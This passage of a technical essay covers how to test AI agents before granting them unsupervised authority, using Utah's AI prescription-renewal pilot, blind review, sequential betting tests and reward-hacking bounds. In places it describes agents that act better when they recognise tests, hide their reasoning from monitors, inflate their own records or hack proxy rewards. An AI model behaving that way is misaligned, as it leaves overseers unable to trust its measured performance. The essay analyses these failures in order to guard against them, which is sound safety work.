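Such changes are sensible, but they alter the system under test. Reviews from before the new questions, or from before any retuning, are evidence about an earlier version. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which physicians found it too cautious. That would probably reduce the 31%, but it could also let through some cases the system was right to escalate, and we couldn't tell from the earlier 91% how many.

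### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment of dose, side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

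The state refused the next day, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it is not evidence that phase two would be safe, because phase two removes the physician's prior approval that this safety depends on.

Other critics focused on that step. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become occasional rather than continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for independently validated evidence first, including evidence on whether the tool misses clinically significant problems.

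Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

By October, Utah was extending the approach. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which another company, Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, review those for the next 500 daily after issue, and then check a weekly sample. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, that would rule out only error rates above about 3%. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for acne creams but wouldn't be for blood thinners. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical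 pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators. This answers one criticism from March, when Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) found no plans for independent evaluation.

### Whether agreement can show improvement

Agreement with physicians can answer only part of the question that the safe rule asks, and a little algebra shows which part.

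Treat each request as a yes-or-no decision with one right answer. Let $u$ be the share of requests on which only the AI is wrong, and $v$ the share on which only the physician is wrong. If both are wrong they have made the same decision, so they disagree only in the other two cases:

$$\text{disagreement}=u+v,\qquad \text{AI's error rate}-\text{physician's error rate}=u-v.$$

An agreement rate gives the sum $u+v$, but improvement depends on the difference $u-v$. With 85% agreement, the AI could be anywhere from 15 percentage points worse than the physicians to 15 points better. With 100% agreement, it would make the same mistakes they do and be exactly as good. A high agreement rate can therefore show that the AI is worse by at most some slack ζ, but no agreement rate can show that it is better.

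To find out who is better, someone has to settle the disagreements. A panel that doesn't know which decision came from the AI could judge them, or the company could follow the patients and see what happened. The panel can skip the cases on which the two agree, since those don't affect the difference between them. At Utah's rates, 250 requests would produce about 38 disagreements, and the AI would have to be right in at least 25 of them to show an improvement at 95% confidence.

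Doctronic's application to the state describes a study of this kind on 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. The study is a better model for evaluation than an agreement rate alone, but people from Doctronic co-wrote it, and it tested diagnosis, not renewals.

Even a panel would compare the AI with the pilot's reviewers, who may be more careful than the physicians who normally renew prescriptions. According to the state's *Policy Memorandum*, ordinary renewals often go through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited individual review, though there is little precise national data on how thorough that review is. The medical board describes a reassessment at every refill. The state and the board disagree about the baseline, and neither has measured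 it. If ordinary renewals are as hurried as the memorandum suggests, the AI could be worse than Doctronic's reviewers and still better than current practice, but if the board is right, an AI that only matched a hurried review would make care worse.

The reviewers also worked from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asks a patient about dizziness, a physician who reads its notes won't know about the dizziness and will approve the renewal. A physician who spoke to the patient might find out. To measure this kind of error, the company would have to let physicians interview some patients themselves.

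### Raw and corrected success

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates two success rates that supervised records often mix. The raw rate, σ, is the share of the agent's outputs that are right before anyone corrects them. The corrected rate is the share that are right afterwards. If a reviewer checks everything and catches a share $c$ of the errors, then

$$\sigma_{\text{corr}}=\sigma+(1-\sigma)\,c.$$

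In Azevedo's example, a raw rate of 0.667 and a catch rate of 0.70 give a corrected rate of 0.90. The corrected rate is 1.35 times the raw one, and Azevedo calls this ratio the masking index. Azevedo concludes that an agent's authority should depend on the raw rate, because the corrected rate also measures the reviewer's diligence.

The example somewhat exaggerates the masking. Its agent is right 80% of the time, but Azevedo's formula gives 0.667 because it discounts old records and, in this example, treats missing evidence as failure. With a raw rate of 0.80, the same reviewer would bring the corrected rate to 0.94, and the index would be about 1.18.

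Masking can also hide a decline. Suppose a software update lowers the refund agent's raw rate from 90% to 80%, and the clerk catches nine in ten of its errors. The agent now makes twice as many mistakes, but the share of requests with the right outcome falls only from 99% to 98%.

The same quantities show how much review a company could remove. To keep the corrected rate at $p$ or higher, the reviewer must check at least a share

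$$\frac{p-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}$$

of the outputs. A refund agent with a raw rate of 92%, working with a clerk who catches 75% of errors, needs review on half of its requests to stay at 95%. This assumes that the clerk picks requests at random, catches the same share of errors as before, and never overrules a correct decision.

### Recording the decision first

A company can measure the raw rate, the share of the agent's decisions that are right before any review, by recording each decision before a reviewer sees it. At the refund desk, the system would lock the agent's final decision in a log. The clerk would then decide the same request without seeing the agent's decision, and an auditor would settle any disagreement without knowing who made which decision.

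The lock prevents the clerk's corrections from improving the agent's score. Hiding the agent's decision from the clerk addresses careless checking, which the American College of Physicians raises as automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of requests, and the clerk examines only half of them and approves the rest unread. The clerk then agrees with the agent 95% of the time, and would agree even more often if they examined fewer requests.

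Utah's published figures compare the system's recommendations with physicians' judgments, so they are closer to a raw rate than the correction rate in *The Digital Apprentice* would be if the reviewer were inattentive. But a physician who reviews a renewal already knows that the system recommended it. Blind review of even a fifth of the cases would show whether this knowledge affects physicians' judgments.

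The method works best when a task consists of one decision. In a longer task, the reviewer's first correction changes everything that follows. If a coding agent chooses the wrong file at step 3 of 20 and a programmer corrects it, the log records one error and then 17 steps that started from the right place. It doesn't record what the agent would have done after its own mistake. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time when the earlier steps are correct will make at least one mistake in 18% of tasks, and the company mainly needs to know whether it would notice and recover.

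### Shadow runs, audits and withdrawn review

In a shadow run, people do the work as before while the agent decides the same cases with no effect on anyone. This gives a raw rate on real cases and is a good first test for renewals and simple refunds. It works less well in a conversation, because the customer answers the clerk's message, not the one the agent would have sent. A shadow run also can't show how customers will behave once they know the agent decides.

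Random audits after release measure the agent working alone on current cases, provided it has no way of knowing which cases will be audited. But the evidence arrives after the promotion, and it accumulates slowly. If Doctronic's system issued 1,000 renewals a month in phase three, a 5% sample would contain 50. Ruling out a serious error rate of 0.5% would take about a year of clean audits. If the system made two serious errors every month, the audit would find one about every ten months. Evidence accumulates much faster in Utah's phase two, because physicians see every renewal shortly after it goes out.

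A company can get similar evidence before the promotion by withdrawing review at random. The refund desk's software could randomly select 5% of small refunds to go ahead without the clerk, and auditors could later score the reviewed and unreviewed refunds without knowing which were which. Both groups contain the same kinds of request from the same weeks, so any systematic difference in outcomes comes from the missing review. This comparison directly measures what the promotion would change, which neither a shadow run nor an agreement rate does.

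The trial is practical for a busy desk. Suppose both arrangements really get 95% of requests right and the shop accepts a drop in accuracy of up to two percentage points. For an 80% chance of passing the t-test, the shop needs about 770 unreviewed requests out of about 15,500 in total. If the agent alone were right 85% of the time, the trial would cause about 77 extra wrong decisions.

A company should do this only with actions it can reverse. A shop can correct a mistaken $20 refund at little cost, but a patient who has taken the wrong drug for a month can't undo it. For irreversible actions, the company has to rely on shadow runs and blind review, and its evidence will be weaker where mistakes do the most harm.

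### When conditions change

Withdrawing review from randomly chosen cases still tests an agent only under present conditions. Fraudsters won't change their habits because one refund in 20 skips the clerk, but they may when every refund does. In Utah, the people who use a new chatbot may also differ from those who will use an established one, and the *Policy Memorandum* mentions an unknown self-selection bias among users. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office judged the risk to typical users small, but the mix of users can change.

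*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) extends safe policy improvement to changing conditions. The method uses importance weights to estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode. It then fits a trend to these estimates to forecast the candidate's future performance, and uses a form of the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval. The candidate passes if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the baseline policy's interval.

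Suppose the refund agent's monthly accuracy over half a year would have been 94%, 93.5%, 93%, 92.5%, 92% and 91.5%, while the current arrangement stayed at 92%. The agent's average is 92.75%, so with enough data it would pass an ordinary test. If the trend continues, its accuracy will fall to 91% next month, so a test based on that forecast would reject it.

Chandak and colleagues' forecast depends on two assumptions about the change. Performance must follow a smooth curve over time, of a form that the user specifies in advance, and the change must not depend on what the agent does. A gradual rise in fraud may meet both conditions, but a jump in fraud because the shop has removed the clerk meets neither, and no trend in the earlier records could reveal it. The method is useful for drift that has already begun, but the change that most threatens premise 3 begins only when the agent is promoted.

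Gradual exposure, described earlier, gives some protection because customers can react to each small step before the shop takes the next. The shop must still keep auditing and be willing to return the clerk to closer supervision.

### Agents that recognise tests

An agent can also behave differently when it appears to be under test, and recent models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, describes more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A model might recognise a test and still act as it would elsewhere, but researchers can no longer assume that a test looks like ordinary work to the model.

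They also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal the difference. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, and more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured violation rate can be far below the true rate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Evaluators will then see violations in 0.05% of their tests, a twentieth of the true rate. With 1,000 tests they will most likely see none. With a million they will see about 500, which gives a narrow confidence interval around 0.05% instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because the agent will still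 recognise most of them.

Evidence from reviewed actions also applies to unreviewed ones if the agent cannot tell which actions will be reviewed. The software can achieve this by deciding at random whether a person will review an action, after the agent has committed to it. For this to continue after a promotion, the company has to keep reviewing some actions at random, and the agent's instructions must not mention that approval has ended.

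Under this arrangement, the agent can still pick up signs of which actions are reviewed. An agent that waits an hour for approval on some actions and no time on others can tell them apart afterwards, and one that remembers earlier sessions may notice that corrections have become rare. The company can check whether this changes the agent's behavior by comparing its locked decisions before and after review becomes less frequent. The comparison will detect a general decline in care fairly quickly, but it is much less likely to detect an agent that behaves differently only on a few irreversible actions, because those are rare and the company can't safely leave them unreviewed.

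## Keeping the guarantee through repeated promotions

Premise 6 is that the guarantee holds over repeated tests, but each δ covers only one test. Before each test, the company must decide when to stop collecting data and which earlier policy to compare the candidate with. The agent may also change between tests.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent takes ten independent tests at δ = 0.05, and the candidate is in truth worse than the baseline every time. The chance that at least one test passes wrongly can be as high as

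$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

This is the worst case, since promoting an agent that really is better can't be a mistake. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* applies the same arithmetic to 100 permissions that an agent earns separately, and gets about 5 mistaken promotions and a 99.4% chance of at least one. Those figures hold only if the agent's failure rate is at the limit for all 100 permissions. If it is at the limit for 50 and the other 50 are safe, the expected number of mistakes is 2.5 and the chance of at least one is 92%.

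The company can prevent this by splitting δ. If it runs ten tests at 0.005 each, the chance that at least one gives a wrong result is at most 5%, even if their errors are correlated. This requires moderately more data. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 104 clean runs instead of 59, and showing a gain of 0.02 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 6,600 trials instead of 3,745.

If the company doesn't know how many tests it will run, it can give test number $k$ an error allowance of δ/[k(k+1)]. These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests the company runs.

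| Test number | Error allowance (total 0.05) | Clean runs to rule out a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 94 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 151 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 239 |

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such a schedule, the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. Each test's probability of wrongly accepting a change, given everything that happened before it, must stay within that test's allowance. Failed tests use up their allowances too, and restarting the software must not reset the count.

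If the company can't collect more data for later tests, the schedule makes those tests harder to pass. In one of Wu, Yin and colleagues' calculations, a candidate has an advantage of 0.10 and a test may use at most 512 paired observations. The candidate has a 28.7% chance of passing at an allowance of 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the allowance for the tenth test. Their choice of test explains part of this drop, since the best possible test would have given the candidate up to a 14.6% chance.

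They also simulated 40 rounds of changes, 2,000 times in each of four settings. With the split allowance, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs adopted a change that wasn't an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used 0.05. But splitting lowered final performance in all four settings, and nearly all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect. A strict lifetime limit therefore makes the most sense where a mistaken promotion could do lasting damage.

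It can also stop promotions. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code, and find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable improvement can go. One way to keep promoting is to limit errors within a moving window. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) do this by returning an old test's error allowance once the test leaves the window. The company's guarantee then covers only a period as long as the window.

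### Daedalus

Thomas and colleagues addressed repeated improvement in 2015 with an algorithm called Daedalus, after the mythical inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the safety test, which at the start contains only the initial policy. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest predicted performance, and collect a fixed number of new trajectories.
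2. Divide them between the training and test sets, then choose and test one candidate as in a single run of the 2015 algorithm.
3. If it passes and also has a higher predicted performance than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

The floor stays at the estimated performance of the initial policy. The limit of kδ for k runs applies here too, and k includes rounds in which nothing changes. At 50 trajectories per round, as in the Mountain Car experiment, 900 trajectories make 18 rounds, so the limit at δ = 0.05 is 90%.

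Emptying the test set makes the next promotion harder, because the new candidate has to pass on new data alone. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a version, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. But those data influenced which policy ran next, and so which trajectories the algorithm used to find its next candidate. That candidate is not independent of the data used to test it, so the guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy.

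Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and the low error rates in their experiments support this. A refund desk has less reason to expect a small bias. If developers read the audit reports and fix the specific mistakes they find there, testing the next version on the old requests will overestimate its performance.

### Stopping when the record looks good

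An ordinary test also assumes that the company chooses the sample size before it sees the results. In practice, according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a team watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough.

Suppose the refund agent is exactly as good as the floor. The shop runs a t-test after every 100 requests, up to 1,000, and promotes the agent the first time it passes. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but the agent has about a 17% chance of passing at least one of the ten. If the shop kept testing indefinitely, the agent would eventually pass, because random variation would push its average above the test's threshold.

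A test based on betting avoids this problem. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent succeeds at most 95% of the time. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true success rate is exactly 95%, the bet is fair:

$$0.95\times\frac{0.99}{0.95}+0.05\times 0.2=1.$$

If the rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. The shop promotes the agent when the stake reaches 20, which is 1/δ for δ = 0.05.

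| Failures | Successes needed | Total runs | Total runs with a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 112 | 113 | 93 |
| 2 | 151 | 153 | 124 |

The betting test takes a little over a fifth more runs than a fixed plan, but the shop can check the results after every request and stop whenever it likes. It also doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. One failure ends a fixed plan of 59 runs, but under the betting rule the agent can make up for it with about 39 more successes.

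### Ville's inequality and its conditions

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville. If $E_n$ is the stake after $n$ runs and the hypothesis is true, then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{n}E_n\ge \tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)\le\delta.$$

To see why, imagine a large number of gamblers who each start with 1 and leave when they have 20. Fair bets can't raise their average wealth above 1, but the average would be above 1 if more than one in 20 of them ever reached 20.

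The inequality requires a stake that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, and the shop must fix each bet before it sees the outcome. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of success on the next run must also be at most 95% whatever has happened so far. An average success rate of 95% is not enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that decides all the outcomes at once. Each run on its own has a 50% chance of success, but after one success all the others are certain to succeed. If the shop tests the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 50%, using a bet that grows its stake by half with each success, the stake passes 20 after eight successes. This happens half the time, so the test rejects a true hypothesis 50% of the time instead of 5%.

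Similarly, a shop's refund agent that gets 95% of all requests right may get every easy one right, and it would then be promoted after a run of 73 easy requests. The shop can prevent this by drawing the audited requests at random.

The size of the bet affects how soon a good agent passes. With the bet above, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 120 runs on average. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time is also better than the hypothesis allows, but it has only about an even chance of ever passing, because each failure loses too much of the stake. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, the average time to pass ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 runs depending on the bet, while the error rate stayed at or below 4.71%. A shop that doesn't know how good its agent is can divide the stake between several bets. If it puts half on the bet above and half on one designed for a 97% agent, 86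 straight successes are enough to pass.

Several tools for AI systems use this inequality. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses it to decide when an output is ready, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose new test cases based on earlier results. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies it within a single task. A separate model scores each of the agent's steps, and E-valuator stops the task when the scores look much more like those of failed tasks than those of successful ones.

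That comparison needs the probabilities of the scores in both kinds of task. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate these, so Ville's threshold may fail. On a set of question-answering tasks with a false alarm limit of 40%, a variant of Ville's threshold wrongly stopped 41% of the successful tasks. E-valuator, which instead sets its threshold from past successful tasks, stopped 31% of the successful tasks and 78% of the unsuccessful ones. The refund desk's betting test doesn't have this problem, because the shop chooses the 95% itself and counts successes directly.

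### A fixed baseline or a moving one

After the first promotion, the shop can compare each new candidate with the original arrangement (a fixed baseline) or with the policy it accepted last (a moving baseline). If every test allows a loss of up to ζ, these losses can add up with a moving baseline. With ζ = 0.02 and 20 stages, the total could reach 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so a refund desk that began with 90% of outcomes right could end with 50% even if every test gave a correct result. With a fixed baseline, no accepted version could fall below 88% unless a test gave a wrong result.

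Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software with a slack of five percentage points. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one of two accuracy measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every pair of updates therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse. The moving baseline let both fall well below their starting values.

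A fixed baseline, by contrast, doesn't protect later gains. If the shop's agent has improved from 90% to 96%, a new version at 91% still beats the original arrangement, so it can replace the 96% version. In another of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, new versions improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and improved for ten periods at a time. The fixed baseline did about as badly as approving everything, while the moving baseline gave the best average performance. A moving baseline is better when the quality of candidates goes up and down, and a fixed one is better when candidates are likely to get steadily worse by small amounts.

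The shop can get most of both benefits by comparing each candidate with every version accepted so far. An accepted candidate can then be at most ζ worse than the best of them, apart from testing errors. The shop doesn't have to split δ among the comparisons for one candidate, because the candidate must pass all of them. This rule prevented the steady decline in the simulations.

The original arrangement is hard to use as a comparison once it has stopped running. Its 90% may have been measured on requests from two years ago, when there was less fraud. A shop that wants a current figure has to keep sending a small random share of requests through the old arrangement.

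### When the agent changes

A test result applies to the policy that was tested. If the provider replaces the model, the agent is a new candidate. A change to its memory or tools can also alter its behaviour. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent saves text from an untrusted tool as a general rule, or replaces a local test program with one that uses the network. Its permission is still in force, although the user approved it for an agent that worked differently.

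They list six kinds of change that can make a permission out of date:

- a new model, instruction or memory that affects how the agent chooses actions
- a new tool, credential or network connection
- a new sub-agent that uses the permission
- a new phase of the task, such as moving from testing code to publishing it
- outside text that the agent stores and later follows
- a weaker monitor, sandbox or approval rule

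The move to publishing shows that evidence can stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. Weakening a safeguard is more serious, because earlier results may have depended on it. For example, if a second copy of the agent's model replaces a human reviewer, the copy may add little protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents that shared a model on 6,000 tasks, and both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

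Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission should list in advance the kinds of change under which it remains valid, and that any other change should suspend it. After a listed change, a company can rerun a fixed set of tasks. Khan and K S propose automatically demoting an agent if such a rerun shows that a model upgrade has pushed a measure past its limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that sandbox results need their own conditions for use elsewhere.

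An agent that remembers its past work changes as it works. The shop can freeze the memory between tests, or it can treat the way the agent learns as part of the policy. In the second case, Wu, Yin and colleagues' distinction between a trained model and a training procedure applies. To certify the procedure, the shop must run the whole learning process several times from the start, because one good result shows only that one version of the agent is good.

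Learning agents create another difficulty when they help produce the evidence. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the 2015 guarantee assumes an environment the learner doesn't change. An agent that writes its own tests breaks this assumption, so the theorem no longer shows that the agent is improving, though it may be. Sengupta's design requires each change to the agent's prompts and tools to pass a betting test, but Sengupta left this test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

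### A ceiling that performance can't raise

Zhang and Zhang also want people to set a ceiling on the agent's authority when they grant a permission. The agent's authority can fall freely below that ceiling and rise up to it with evidence. If $B$ is the set of effects the ceiling permits and $P$ is the set the agent has earned, the system allows only the effects in both sets, $P\cap B$. A refund agent with a good record might have its limit raised from $20 to $200, but if closing accounts is outside the ceiling, only a new decision by the shop could allow it.

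They argue that an agent can often influence its own record. For example, it could split large claims into many small, easy ones to get a higher limit. If the agent can produce all the evidence for each promotion, the system's real security limit is the highest level on the ladder, whatever the agent's current level. Evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit, can support a lower limit.

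A safety test with outside auditors and randomly chosen cases meets that condition, so the argument doesn't make such tests useless. It is a reason to add a ceiling, though, because the ceiling holds even if the test is wrong. Zhang and Zhang prove this assuming that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every consequential action and correctly identifies its possible effects. They offer no measurements, and they acknowledge that a high ceiling gives little protection while a low one interrupts useful work. The ceiling also doesn't ensure that the actions below it are good.

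### Why demotion needs less evidence

The safe rule requires strong evidence before the company leaves the baseline. Returning requires less evidence because people already accept the baseline. If a week with a bad agent does ten times as much harm as a week of unnecessary approvals, demotion has the lower expected harm once the probability that the agent is bad exceeds one in 11, or about 9%.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, builds in this asymmetry. It recommends three, five and then eight working cycles without a critical error before successive promotions. One critical error leads to immediate demotion, as do two cycles in a row with too many ordinary errors. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

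A rule that demotes an agent for any error would be too sensitive. An agent that gets 99% of requests right and handles 100 a day makes at least one mistake on 63% of days. If each demotion means it has to earn its promotion again, the agent will keep moving up and down, and every new promotion is another test that uses up some of δ. *The Digital Apprentice* therefore bases demotion on an error rate. It also requires new evidence and a new human authorization before the agent moves up again.

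The promotion test can't also trigger demotion, because it ends once the stake reaches 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software kept an agent's certificate through 340 consecutive failures. The shop needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the agent is still right at least 95% of the time. Each failure could double this stake and each success multiply it by 0.90/0.95. If the agent's accuracy falls to 90%, the stake takes about 155 requests on average to reach 20, but only about 90 to reach 5. The lower threshold allows up to a 20% chance of wrongly demoting an agent that is right exactly 95% of the time, which may be acceptable if the clerk is still available. A long good record would shrink the stake almost to zero, and the alarm would then come late, so the shop should start a new bet every month or so and accept some extra false alarms.

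Demotion prevents only later mistakes. An agent with 90% accuracy makes about nine wrong decisions in the 90 requests it handles before losing its authority, which is tolerable only if someone can reverse them. When a single failure is a disaster, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the mistake that would justify demotion has already done the harm. The company therefore has to require much stronger evidence before promoting the agent to take irreversible actions, or keep those actions above the ceiling.

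## When the reward measures the wrong thing

Premise 2 is that the reward scores what people care about. Every bound so far concerns the reward the company measures. When that reward differs from the outcome people want, it is called a proxy reward, and the outcome is called the true reward. A company can collect plenty of unsupervised data, compute a valid bound, split δ correctly across its tests and still promote an agent that does worse work, because the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell.

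### More tickets closed, fewer problems solved

Suppose a software company has an agent that answers support tickets, with a person approving each reply. The company scores a ticket 1 if it closes within a week and 0 otherwise, but the true reward is whether the customer's problem is solved. The agent and the approver together close 80% of tickets in time and solve 76% of the problems. The agent alone would close 90% in time but solve only 65% of the problems, because it closes a ticket whenever the customer has been silent for a day.

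If the company tests the agent on 1,000 tickets with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 86% on the share it closes. This is above 80%, so the agent passes. The bound is correct, since the agent does close 90% of tickets, but it doesn't measure how many problems the agent solves.

As with evidence gathered under supervision, more data makes the mistake more likely. The agent's chance of passing is 21% with 100 tickets, 95% with 300, and nearly 100% with 1,000. This happens because a larger sample shrinks the margin in the bound but doesn't change the gap between closing tickets and solving problems.

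### A definition of reward hacking

People choose proxies for a reason. Under the current arrangement, most closed tickets belong to customers whose problems are solved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition on this. A proxy $\tilde R$ is r-correlated with the true reward $R$ if, across the situations and actions that the baseline produces,

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde\rho(\pi_b)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\rho(\pi_b)}{\sigma}\right]=r>0.$$

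Here $\tilde\rho$ and $\rho$ are average performance measured by the proxy and by the true reward, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the baseline. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the baseline. The safe rule is meant to prevent this outcome.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. A program trained to maximise average speed learns to park a car on the ramp, so that traffic on the highway never slows down for merging cars, while everyone behind the parked car waits indefinitely.

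The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations the baseline seldom reaches. A reward model trained on the baseline's records can therefore be accurate on those records and still be open to hacking. If its mean squared error on them is 10% of the variance in the true reward, r is at least 0.9, but the model could still be wrong by any amount about a blocked ramp.

### A bound on the true improvement

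If the correlation is known, it limits how far the true reward can fall. Let $d_b(x)$ be the share of time that the baseline spends in situation-action pair $x$, with later steps weighted less, and $d_c(x)$ the same share for the candidate. The chi-squared divergence measures how different these shares are:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(d_c(x)-d_b(x))^2}{d_b(x)}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any candidate that never enters a pair the baseline never enters,

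$$\frac{\rho(\pi_c)-\rho(\pi_b)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde\rho(\pi_c)-\tilde\rho(\pi_b)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof puts both rewards on a common scale and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the baseline, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. Switching to the candidate can change that mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

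The support desk example shows how the bound works. The table adds a second agent, which also closes 90% of tickets, but by following up on the ones that would have stayed open.

| Share of tickets | With approver | Hasty agent | Thorough agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, problem solved | 74% | 64% | 83.25% |
| Closed, problem not solved | 6% | 26% | 6.75% |
| Open, problem solved | 2% | 1% | 1% |
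| Open, problem not solved | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| All problems solved | 76% | 65% | 84.25% |

Under the baseline, the correlation between closing and solving is 0.77. The two agents have the same proxy gain, but the divergence is 0.73 for the hasty agent and 0.06 for the thorough one. The theorem guarantees that the thorough agent solves at least 5 percentage points more problems than the baseline. It allows a loss of up to 16 points for the hasty agent, so a company using the theorem would not promote that agent.

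A weaker correlation reduces what the theorem can guarantee. With r = 0.3 and the thorough agent's divergence, it can guarantee an improvement of at most 1.6 points. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound is never above zero.

The bound also depends on what the company can observe. If its log showed only whether each ticket was open or closed, both agents would have a divergence of 0.06, and the formula would wrongly guarantee a 5-point improvement from the hasty agent. If the company could tell which tickets had been solved, it would count those. In practice, it would have to compute the divergence from everything in the log, such as how long customers had been silent before a ticket closed. It doesn't need to know which details affect the true reward, but the log must contain them.

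### Why limiting action probabilities isn't enough

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually add a penalty for changing the model's action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind can guarantee that true reward improves. No matter how the developer scales the penalty, there is some task in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

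Small changes in behaviour at each step can add up to large changes in the situations the agent reaches. Suppose the baseline has a 1% chance of an error it can't recover from at each step of a long task, and the candidate has a 2% chance. The two policies are almost identical at any single step, but after 100 steps the baseline has made the error in 63% of tasks and the candidate in 87%. In one of the paper's simulations, a program that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step lets the patient's blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Limiting the divergence between the situations the two policies reach catches this drift.

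The two kinds of limit are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ once an agent holds a conversation or uses tools.

The chi-squared divergence also has an advantage over the KL divergence, the usual measure in chatbot training. When the new policy makes something far more likely than the baseline did, the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

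### Results in five simulations

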